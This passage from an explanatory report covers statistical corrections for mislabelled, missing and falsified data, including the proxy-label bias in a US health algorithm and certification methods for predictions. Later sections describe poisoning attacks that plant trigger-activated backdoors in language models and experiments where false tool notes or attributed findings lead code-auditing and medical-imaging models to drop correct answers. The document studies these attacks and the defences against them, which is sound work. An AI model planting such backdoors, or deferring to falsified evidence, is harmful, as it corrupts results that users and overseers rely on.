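4. Use the counts to estimate the transition matrix, and send the likely errors to someone for checking.

For example, the model might give families labelled as overcrowded an average overcrowding score of 70%, which becomes the threshold for that label. A family labelled as not overcrowded would then go on the list if it scored 85%, but not if it scored 60%. Using a separate threshold for each label helps when a model tends to give lower scores for one label than for another.

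The method works best on scattered errors. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, as in the earlier example of the missing small digits, the models' scores will match the wrong labels. The list will also include some unusual families whose labels are correct. The list is therefore useful for deciding which records to check first, but not reliable enough to justify changing records automatically.

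### Prediction-powered inference

The misclassification formula uses a validation sample only to measure error rates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method of the same name for scientific data. The method uses the sample to measure the model's average error directly and then subtracts it.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 cases and finds 12% positive. Staff then draw another 500 cases at random and determine the correct label for each. The model labels 13% of these 500 as positive, but only 10% really are, so it overstates the rate by three percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%.

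The 95% interval has to allow for chance in both sets of cases. It extends either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(*v*/*n* + *w*/*N*)

where *n* is the number of checked cases, *N* is the number with only a machine label, *w* is the variance of the machine labels, and *v* is the variance of the model's error, meaning its label minus the truth, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The second term is tiny when *N* is large, so the width depends mostly on how often the model errs in the checked cases. If the three-point gap came from 25 false positives and 10 false negatives, the margin is 2.4 points, and the interval runs from 6.6% to 11.4%.

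Other methods give different answers from the same data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels without correction | 12.0% | 0.6 |
| The 500 checked cases alone | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Misclassification formula | 8.7% | 3.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.0% | 2.4 |
| Tuned version | 9.4% | 2.0 |

Like the roadside sensor that always read too high, the uncorrected labels are misleading: they give the smallest margin of error but the least reliable estimate. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) warns that even highly accurate predictions can lead to false conclusions when analysts treat them as measurements. In tests on real data, *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that uncorrected estimates were sometimes off by a third or more.

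The misclassification formula does worse here than ignoring the machine labels, because it estimates the false negative rate from only 50 truly positive cases and does not use the fact that 10% of a random sample were positive. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the misclassification formula in large samples. The older formula, which dates from 1978 and which some readers will have learned as the standard remedy, is still useful when the error rates carry over and the checked cases are not a random sample, for instance because staff chose equal numbers of yes and no cases.

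In this example, adding the 10,000 machine labels to the checked cases gives a modest gain, narrowing the margin about as much as 100 extra checks would. A better model, with 15 false positives and no false negatives, would reduce the margin to 1.6 points. With 60 false positives and 45 false negatives, the margin would grow to 4.1 points, and the office would do better to discard the machine labels. The tuned version, from *PPI++* (2023), protects against this by giving the machine labels less weight when they agree poorly with the truth, so its margin is essentially never wider than that of the checked cases alone.

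Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the basic method on data with known answers, counting how many checked cases it took to establish a finding. To show that forest loss had occurred in the Amazon, they needed 21 checked plots instead of 35. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 checked images instead of 449. The proportional reduction was much smaller in a study of health insurance, where the number fell from 6,653 to 5,569. In every test, the interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

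### What a validation sample has to be like

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how accurate the model is, but it makes strong assumptions about the checked cases. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions.

- The checked cases come from the same population as the rest, normally by random selection.
- The model learned from other data. If it has already seen the checked cases, it will do unusually well on them, and the interval will be too narrow. Statisticians call this double-dipping.
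- The information the model needs is available for every case.

An operator can rarely test the first two from the data, so it has to make sure they hold when it plans the sample. It can easily break the first for a sensible reason. The housing office knows that 300 of its 400 wrong household records are among the 1,000 oldest, so it has reason to check those most closely. If it checks 200 old records and 200 others, it will find about 62 errors and might conclude that 16% of all its records are wrong. That figure is too high because old records are only a tenth of the total. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 4%, which is correct. Kluger and colleagues extended the method to such samples in 2025, and also to cases selected in clusters, such as all the homes in one street.

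Weights can't correct a sample that people have selected themselves into. If the office checks records by telephone, families who have moved out may never answer, and their records are the most likely to be wrong. In tests by Song and colleagues, every method gave biased results when the missing answer itself affected whether a case was checked, including the method that used only checked cases. The office would need another way to reach those families, such as home visits to a random selection.

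Careless checking can spoil a sample too. If clerks check household sizes against old copies of the same forms, they will confirm any errors, and the office will wrongly measure an error rate of zero.

A sound sample can't make up for very poor labels. In Fiedler's biology test, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval did not include the true lead of 4.8. Label errors also affect prediction sets, which a later section covers.

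### A correct record of the wrong thing

In all the examples so far, the label was a faulty record of the quantity that mattered, but a label can also be a perfect record of a proxy. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found such a proxy label in software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

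The software was meant to find the patients who most needed care, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care. Sicker patients cost more on average, and insurers keep good records of what they pay. The researchers compared scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

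In predicting cost, the software treated the two groups almost equally. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including barriers to reaching care and lower trust in doctors. Leaving race out of the software's inputs made no difference to this problem. When the researchers simulated a selection in which Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick, the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

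None of the corrections described above would have revealed the fault. An auditor comparing the recorded costs with the original bills would have found no discrepancies. The false positive and false negative rates would have been zero, the transition matrix would have had 100% along its diagonal, and prediction-powered inference would have subtracted nothing. More data would only have made the model better at predicting cost.

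The gap between cost and need differs by race, so correcting cost with a single error rate for everyone would leave the bias in place. Raising or lowering all the scores by the same rule would also keep patients in the same order, so the same people would be in the top 3%. Estimating a separate error rate for each group would require a validation sample in which someone had measured need itself. An operator that has decided how to measure need can train the model on that measure instead of correcting cost.

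Obermeyer and colleagues tried this by training three new models in the same way on different labels.

| Label | Share of all costs among the top 3% of patients | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

The models were similarly accurate by the usual measures, but the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions and corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled; they would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

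The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Choosing such a label still requires judgement, because health has no single measure. Even a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis, so it may miss conditions in patients who rarely see a doctor.

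## Checking whether a decision survives every plausible correction

When an operator knows which errors are possible but not how common they are, it can check whether its decision would be the same for every result the true data could give.

### Bounds on missing data

Suppose the housing office asks 1,000 families whether they want to move. Of the 900 that answer, 540 (60%) say yes. If the 100 that didn't reply would all have said no, the true share of families that want to move is 540 of 1,000, or 54%. If they would all have said yes, it is 640 of 1,000, or 64%. As long as the 900 answers are correct, the true share must be between 54% and 64%.

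In general, if *p* is the share of yes answers among the replies and *m* is the share of families that did not reply, the bounds are

lowest rate = *p*(1 − *m*)  and  highest rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + *m*.

The distance between the bounds is always *m*, here ten percentage points. A survey of 100,000 families with the same response rate would have the same ten-point range, though its ordinary margin of error would be much smaller. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that, except in special cases, an exact figure requires an untestable assumption about the missing answers. The usual assumption is that the missing families resemble the others, which gives 60%, but the bounds don't require that assumption.

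If the office will put up a new building when more than half of families want to move, it can go ahead, because the lowest possible rate is 54%. If the plan requires 60%, the decision depends on the 100 missing families, at least 60 of whom would have to want to move. If staff are confident that between 40 and 80 of the missing families would say yes, the bounds narrow to 58% and 62%. If up to 30 of the 900 recorded answers could be wrong, the original bounds widen to 51% and 67%.

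### Possible worlds and certain predictions

The same reasoning applies to a model's predictions. The error model now lists the permitted values for each doubtful entry, without probabilities. A *possible world* is any complete dataset consistent with that list. The survey has about 10³⁰ possible worlds, one for each combination of answers that the 100 missing families could have given. A *certain prediction* is one that is the same in every possible world. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*, adapted the idea from database research, where a "certain answer" is one that holds whatever the missing values are.

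For example, a nearest-neighbour model gives a new case the label of the most similar past case. Suppose the office has inspected three homes. Home A has 20 m² of floor space per person and is not overcrowded. Home B has 8 m² and is overcrowded. Home C is also overcrowded, but its floor space is missing and could be 9, 12 or 15 m² per person. Two new families apply, one with 11 m² per person and the other with 17 m².

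| Floor space of home C | Nearest to the 11 m² family | Prediction | Nearest to the 17 m² family | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m² | Home C | Overcrowded | Home A | Not overcrowded |
| 12 m² | Home C | Overcrowded | Home A | Not overcrowded |
| 15 m² | Home B | Overcrowded | Home C | Overcrowded |

For the 11 m² family, the prediction is certain. The nearest home changes with the missing value, but the answer does not, so the office does not need to look the value up. For the 17 m² family, two of the three possible values give one answer and the third gives the other. This means a two-thirds probability of the first answer only if the three values are equally likely.

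A certain prediction can still be wrong, because certainty guarantees only that the model would have made the same prediction if it had been trained on the true data. That guarantee fails if the list of plausible values omits the true one. For example, an error model for stolen plates that allowed for one wrong character, but not for missing characters, would have excluded the true version of the Los Angeles entry.

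### A shortcut for nearest-neighbour models

Checking the worlds one at a time soon becomes impossible, because 10,000 records with five permitted values each produce 5^10,000 worlds. Karlaš and colleagues found a shortcut for yes/no questions that requires checking only two worlds.

To check whether any world could produce a yes, the program builds the world most favourable to yes. It gives every past case labelled yes the permitted value most similar to the new case, and every past case labelled no the least similar. If the model still predicts no in this world, it predicts no in every world. The program then does the reverse for no. In the example, the world most favourable to "not overcrowded" for the 11 m² family puts home C at 15 m². Home B is then the nearest, so the model still predicts "overcrowded", and the prediction is certain.

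The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of permitted values, which is 50,000 for the 10,000 records. Counting how many worlds support each answer takes somewhat longer. Both results are exact, but they apply only to nearest-neighbour models and assume that the labels of the past cases are correct. If the program cannot exploit how a model works, the only general method is to retrain the model in every world.

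### Linear models with wrong labels

In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) deal with wrong labels. They use *dataset multiplicity* to mean that many datasets could be the correct version of the one an operator has, and that each might produce a different model. They solve the problem exactly for linear regression, which predicts by adding up weighted inputs.

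In such a model, the score for a new case is also a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend only on the inputs, so the program can calculate how much the score would change if any one label were wrong. It finds the worst result that *k* wrong labels could cause by changing the *k* labels with the largest effect.

Suppose a positive score means yes, and an applicant scores 0.30. Correcting the four most influential labels would lower the score by 0.12, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05. Correcting the first three would bring it down to 0.02, which is still a yes, but correcting all four would bring it to −0.03. The decision therefore survives any three corrections but not every set of four.

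Meyer and colleagues applied the test to three datasets. The models predicted whether people in Wisconsin earned more than $50,000, whether a lender approved a mortgage, and whether a handwritten digit was a 1 or a 7.

| Share of training labels that may be wrong | Income predictions that could change | Mortgage predictions that could change | Digit predictions that could change |
|---|---|---|---|
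| 0.1% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 49.3% | 38.7% | 15.6% |
| 2% | 76.7% | 66.3% | 39.2% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 86.9% |

The table shows how many predictions an operator could not be sure of if it knew only the maximum number of label errors. It does not show that a 1% error rate would reverse half of the income predictions, because each prediction has its own most damaging set of labels, and scattered errors would rarely fall on exactly that set.

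Knowing more about which labels could be wrong can greatly increase the share of predictions that survive every plausible correction. With 12% of labels in doubt, no income prediction survived. When the researchers assumed that only White people's "over $50,000" labels could be wrong, more than 60% survived, although White people made up over 80% of the data. Choosing an assumption is partly a judgement about society. A pay gap could mean that women's recorded salaries are too low or that men's are too high, and each explanation leads to a different set of possible corrections. In four of the five US states tested, predictions for men survived more often than predictions for women, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

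The exact test took 37 seconds for 1,000 people and 384 seconds for 10,000. A faster version took 31 seconds for 10,000. It calculates a separate range for each of the model's weights and uses these ranges for every case. The ranges include combinations of weights that no possible version of the data would produce, so the faster version can prove that a prediction is certain but not that it is uncertain. It also misses many certain predictions. In one comparison with 2% of labels in doubt, about 80% of predictions were certain, but the faster version confirmed none of them.

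### Training on every possible dataset at once

The inputs may be uncertain as well as the labels. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) handles both by training a linear model on all the possible worlds together. It represents the uncertain data as a *zonotope*, a geometric shape whose points are all the combinations of a few unknown quantities, each between −1 and 1.

For example, if home C could have any floor space from 9 to 15 m² per person, the program writes it as 12 + 3*e*, where *e* is an unknown number between −1 and 1. It keeps *e* throughout the calculation, so it can track repeated uses of the same unknown. Subtracting home C's floor space from itself gives (12 + 3*e*) − (12 + 3*e*) = 0. A program that stored only the range 9 to 15 would get a range of −6 to 6. Training uses the same values many times, so this unnecessary widening would build up.

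The method applies gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps, to the whole shape instead of a single dataset. When a step produces a result that is not a zonotope, the program encloses it in a slightly larger zonotope. Zhu and colleagues derived formulas for the shape that further steps leave unchanged. That final shape contains every model that any possible world could produce and gives a range of predictions for each new case.

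If the whole range lies on one side of the decision threshold, the decision is certain. If the range crosses the threshold, the decision may or may not depend on the doubtful data, because the enclosing shape is larger than it needs to be. The researchers tested the method on a laptop with small datasets. The ranges became looser as the uncertainty grew, and the method needs enough *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the model's weights small. It is also hard to extend beyond linear models. *Learning from Imperfect Data*, a tutorial by Salimi, lists separate tests for other types of model, including decision trees. Related techniques can certify a model against records that an attacker has altered, as the next section explains.

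### Questions a person has not answered

Data can also be missing from the live input, as when someone has filled in only half a questionnaire. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Remaining Answers Change the Prediction?*, compare the problem to calling an election before all the votes are in. The leader has won if no split of the remaining votes could change the result.

The method works for models in which each answer adds its own amount to the score of each possible prediction. For each rival to the leading prediction, the program gives every unanswered question the answer that most favors that rival over the leader, then adds up the effects. If the leader stays ahead of every rival, no set of answers can change the prediction. The result is exact, and the main calculation grows in proportion to the number of predictions multiplied by the number of questions.

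The researchers tested it on ratings of three simulated psychiatric interviews by 108 clinicians, and on ratings of 126 counselling demonstrations by ten experts. They hid half of each person's earlier ratings and predicted how that person would rate other items. Only 5.4% of the clinician predictions and 10.5% of the counselling predictions would have stayed the same whatever the hidden ratings were. When the program first revealed the ratings that could change the scores most, these shares rose to 13.7% and 28.6%. Settling every prediction took an average of 49 of the 50 ratings for a clinician, and all 64 for a counselling expert.

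Some of the settled predictions were wrong, including about 10% of those for clinicians when the program chose the order. With another model on the clinician data, 12.6% of the settled predictions were wrong, compared with 11.5% of an equal number selected for having the highest confidence scores. An operator that mainly wants few errors should therefore select by confidence. The check is useful instead for deciding whether to ask more questions.

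A high pass rate does not show that a model is accurate, since a model that ignored the answers altogether would pass every time. One crude model, which used only how often each clinician had given each rating, passed the check on 81% of its predictions but was right 63% of the time. The researchers' main model was right 77% of the time.

### When the bounds are too wide

The survey statistician William Cochran devised bounds for missing answers in the 1950s but abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful. Wide bounds are still a problem. If half the answers to a survey are missing, the bounds are 50 percentage points apart. Similarly, an operator that can vouch for only 5% of its predictions has learned little about which ones to act on.

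From a wide range, the operator can at least see that its data do not settle the matter and that any narrower figure rests on an assumption. For a simple rate, the width does not show which record to check next, although defenders of the approach argue that it can. Each missing family that the housing office reaches narrows the range by 0.1 points, whichever family it is. The office can use the bounds only to decide when to stop. If the building plan required 55%, ten more yes answers would be enough.

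Some records affect a model's predictions much more than others. Home C's floor space matters for the 17 m² family but not for the 11 m² one. Karlaš and colleagues built CPClean, a program based on this principle. It takes a set of complete cases and counts how many possible worlds support each prediction for them. For each incomplete record, it estimates how much of the disagreement between worlds would disappear if someone supplied the true values. A person looks up the record with the largest expected effect, and the program repeats these steps until every prediction for the complete cases is certain.

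The researchers tested CPClean on six datasets. In five, they deleted values themselves, more often from the columns that mattered most to the predictions. The sixth listed baby products from shopping websites and had real gaps, which they filled by searching the web. For each method, they measured how much of the accuracy lost to missing values it recovered, compared with filling every gap with the column's average or most common value. They also tried stopping early, when checking another tenth of the records improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

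| Dataset | Accuracy with gaps filled by default | Accuracy with true values | Incomplete records checked to make all predictions certain | Records checked when stopping early | Lost accuracy recovered when stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme | 79.6% | 93.3% | 54% | 20% | 96% |
| Bank | 64.1% | 76.7% | 83% | 80% | 99% |
| Puma | 62.7% | 73.3% | 68% | 40% | 72% |
| Nursery | 57.2% | 99.5% | 28% | 28% | 93% |
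| Sick | 92.8% | 94.5% | 20% | 10% | 142% |
| Baby products | 66.2% | 84.2% | 100% | 50% | 90% |

(The 142% means that the model did slightly better than one trained on the true values, which can happen by chance when the difference is small.)

On the whole, these results support the defenders. In the first five datasets, CPClean with early stopping recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on average after a person had checked 36% of the incomplete records, while the best automatic method for filling gaps recovered only 14% of the lost accuracy. In the Bank data, checking half the records in CPClean's order recovered almost 80% of the lost accuracy, while checking them in a random order recovered about 50%. The program usually took about ten seconds to choose the next record. It took 35 seconds for the baby products, where a person needed about two minutes to look up a record by hand.

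CPClean's advantage largely disappeared when the researchers deleted values at random. Missing values then reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and automatic filling usually recovered about as much as CPClean did. The tests also made checking look easier than it is, because a program took the person's place and always chose the permitted value closest to the truth. Salimi warns that real repairs can introduce new errors while appearing to solve the problem.

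Making every prediction certain took much more checking than making the predictions accurate. The missing brand of a baby product could be any of 60 names, which allowed so many possible versions of the data that the researchers had to check every incomplete record before all the predictions were certain. An operator that stops halfway gets most of the accuracy but has no guarantee for some cases. It can still identify those cases and may refer them to a person.

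## Data falsified on purpose

People who falsify records on purpose choose the errors that help them most. In the earlier example of an applicant whose approval depended on four influential labels, random errors would rarely affect exactly those four, but an attacker who understood the model would target them. A worst-case bound may therefore be realistic for fraud even if it is too pessimistic for accidental errors.

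People who falsify data also adapt to the checks. If the housing office starts checking every household that claims more than six people, dishonest families will claim six, and last year's error rate becomes a poor guide to this year's. Random checks often miss a few well-chosen changes. If someone has falsified five of the office's 10,000 records, a random sample of 400 will miss all five about 82% of the time.

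False data can enter a system in three ways. Applicants can misreport their own details, attackers can alter the data a model learns from, and anyone with access can leave false evidence where a model will read it while handling a case.

### Applicants who misreport

*Strategic Classification* (2015) treats misreporting as a game in which an organisation publishes a decision rule and each applicant then decides whether to change the details that the rule uses. According to *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), applicants make the change as long as they gain more from the better decision than they lose by making it.

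Suppose the housing office wants to give larger flats to families with at least 60 points on a scale of need. A larger flat is worth $520 to a family, and each false point costs the family $50 in effort and risk. Falsifying its score is therefore worthwhile for a family only if it needs no more than ten false points to qualify.

| Family's true points | Published cut-off of 60 | Published cut-off of 70 |
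|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Refused | Refused |
| 50–59 | Gets a flat by misreporting | Refused |
| 60–69 | Gets a flat honestly | Gets a flat only by misreporting |
| 70 or more | Gets a flat honestly | Gets a flat honestly |

The higher cut-off gives flats to the right families only if those with 60 to 69 points lie. An honest family with 65 points gets no flat. A family with 62 points also gets none if lying costs it $100 a point, because it can afford only five false points.

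Organisations often keep their rules secret to prevent this, notably in credit scoring. The 2015 paper accepts that secrecy may sometimes be necessary but warns (in a passage quoted in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, 2021) that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that applicants who do not know the rule still try to manipulate it. Secrecy can also add errors. If the office hides its cut-off of 70, an eligible family with 62 points might guess that the cut-off is 66, add only four points and be refused.

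Applicants can also leave out information. Most US colleges require a score from at least one of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and applicants usually take whichever suits them better. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) notes that an organisation can reject incomplete files if every applicant has the missing information. Doing so would be unfair to honest applicants who never had it.

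People can respond to a rule without misrepresenting anything. A student can raise a grade average by choosing easier classes or by learning more, and only choosing easier classes makes the average misleading. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models responses like learning more, where the action that changes the data also improves the outcome. An organisation can encourage such responses by relying on details that are hard to fake, such as a birth registration instead of a family's own count.

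### Poisoned training data

Poisoning can make a model less accurate in general or plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because they rarely contain the trigger.

Language models learn from huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can post. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They mixed the training text with 100, 250 or 500 documents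 designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were too few. The largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. The same was true of *fine-tuning*, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken a backdoor.

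Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and Anthropic cautioned that the result might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 250 poisoned documents failed to teach an AI agent a harmful action, but that when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, the backdoor survived all the clean training that followed. In the most effective version, the smallest of three models took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts, and the largest did so on 93%. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a single model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, but many did with about 1,000 or more. The number needed seems to depend on the behaviour and the stage of training, and 250 is not a general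 threshold.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting comments on web pages and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would survive collection and filtering. In their tests, larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning on clean data, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The results may differ because the teams planted different things, a preference for one company over another in one study and a triggered action in the other.

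Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 5,000 lists of numbers, all requested by a user called Michael and written by a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists requested by other users, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They suggest that the clean lists provided a contrast, because nothing in the original 5,000 separated the name from the task. Testing those 5,000 lists alone would therefore have revealed nothing wrong.

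Some people try to poison training data outside laboratories. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that encourages people to publish corrupted material for future models to train on, but notes that companies' filtering makes this much harder than it sounds. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* cites a January 2025 experiment in which replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat harmful medical errors.

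### Medians and votes

One defence is to limit how much any single record can change the result. For example, suppose five building managers report how many days a repair usually takes, and some replace their honest answer with 1,000.

| Reports (days) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11 | 11 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12, 1,000 | 208 | 11 |
| 9, 10, 11, 1,000, 1,000 | 406 | 11 |
| 9, 10, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 604 | 1,000 |

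A single falsified report can shift the mean by any amount, because the mean depends on the size of every value. The median depends only on the middle value, so it stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half of the reports are falsified.

False reports can still move the median within the range of the honest ones. If 10% of reports are false and all of those are too high, the median rises above about 56% of the honest reports. If 40% are false, it rises above about 83% of them. Using the median as a defence therefore depends on most reports being honest and on the honest reports being fairly close together. It does not correct an error that all the managers share.

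*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies a similar idea to training. A fixed rule divides the training records into parts, a separate model learns from each part, and the models vote on each new case. Since each record belongs to only one part, adding or deleting a record can change at most one vote.

Suppose 70 of 100 models vote yes and 30 vote no. Each vote that an attacker switches narrows the lead of 40 by two. After 19 switches the result is 51 to 49, still a yes, and a twentieth would produce a tie. In general, if the leading answer has *v* votes and the runner-up has *w*, the result is safe against

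(*v* − *w* − 1) / 2, rounded down,

added or deleted records. For altered records, the guarantee depends on how the rule assigns them. If it uses a case number that the attacker can't change, an altered record stays in its part, and 19 alterations cannot reverse the result. If it uses the contents of the record, an alteration may move the record from one part to another and affect two votes, so the guarantee covers only nine.

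The strength of the guarantee varies with the task. For handwritten digits, at least half of the test images were safe against more than 500 added or deleted training images. The figure was nine for small colour photographs in ten categories and 20 for German traffic signs. Using more models permits a larger lead in the vote but makes each model less accurate, because each learns from a smaller share of the data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, this kind of voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

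The vote also protects against backdoors, provided the attacker cannot succeed by changing the live input alone. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this assumption explicitly. A safe vote can still be wrong, just as a confident prediction can. The method is hard to apply to large language models, since protection against 250 added documents would require a lead of at least 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 separately trained models.

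### Checking the source

An operator can also check the *provenance* of its data, meaning where each item came from, when someone recorded it and what has happened to it since. This can catch a record that someone altered after a trusted source supplied it. But a record that passes is reliable only if its history is genuine and the source was right. The Los Angeles plate entry would have passed, because a real sheriff's station had made it.

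For web text, Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources, giving anonymous text less weight and screening for poison. They warn that this may fail because their poisoned documents looked like ordinary prose, and so few were needed that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. They think it is more practical to limit what the finished agent can do, for example by having a person confirm risky actions. Anthropic is more hopeful about inspection and calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender examines the data and the model. The defender's advantage is smaller if, as in the German experiment, the poison works only in combination with other data.

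Comparing a statement with an independent source can reveal that it is false even when its provenance is fully documented. The housing office could check a family's claimed size against school and birth records. This assumes that the second source did not copy from the first and that the same person cannot falsify both. The two sources must also record the same quantity, which the fortnightly reports and annual tax totals compared in Robodebt did not.

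### False assurances in code audits

False evidence can mislead a model even if its training data were clean. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites research showing that popular chatbots refer users to sites linked to the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts. Two experiments from 2026 measured how AI models respond to specific pieces of false evidence.

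*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied language models that check computer code for security flaws. Developers often give such models notes from a static-analysis tool, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of real functions, each a flawed version and its repaired version, and ran 16,572 audits on 11 model configurations from four vendors. They wrote their own analysis tool so that they could control which notes were true.

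Some flawed functions came with a false assurance, a note claiming that a missing safety check was present. Some repaired functions came with a false alarm, a note claiming that a check was missing when it was there. The model could discover either falsehood by reading the code. The researchers compared its verdicts with those it gave when it had true notes about the same operations.

False assurances reduced the model deepseek-chat's detection rate for flawed functions from 75% to 64%, and false alarms raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. The researchers then tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

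The models' answers suggest that this happens because a note saying a check is missing prompts the model to look for it, while a note saying it is present gives the model a reason to move on. Deepseek-chat could usually recognise a false assurance but often did not check the claim. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, yet when the researchers asked it separately whether each claim was true, it rejected 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances.

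The size of the effect varied. The model qwen-plus lost almost nothing on the first set of functions but 11 points on another. Models that called nearly everything flawed could not be misled as much. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points.

Liu and Gao tried several remedies on deepseek-chat. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the model's detection rate when the notes contained false assurances. The first tests used two different sets of functions, so small differences between remedies mean little.

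| Remedy | First test | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to quote the code before relying on a note | 11 | Not tested |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | 18 | 8 |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | No effect | Not tested |
| Remove all assurances | No effect | Not tested |
| Ask for a verdict before showing the notes | 5 | Not tested |
| Check each note in a separate step and withhold rejected notes | 6 | Not tested |
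| Check each note in a separate step and list rejected notes as contradicted | 13 | 12 |

Only the last remedy gave a statistically clear gain on new functions, and it did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. With qwen-plus, the gain was six points, which could be due to chance. The rewording looked best at first but gave no clear gain on new functions, which shows the risk of choosing a prompt on the same cases used to measure it. Showing where a note came from had no effect, even though the printed line contradicted the note.

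### Falsified findings in medical imaging

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) ran a much smaller experiment with 20 yes/no questions about radiology images and four of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model first answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. In one version the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could call, and in another it was a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

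The table covers only cases in which the first answer was correct.

| Model | Cases | Gave up the correct answer after the tool's finding | Gave up the correct answer after the "radiologist's" finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 8% | 77% |

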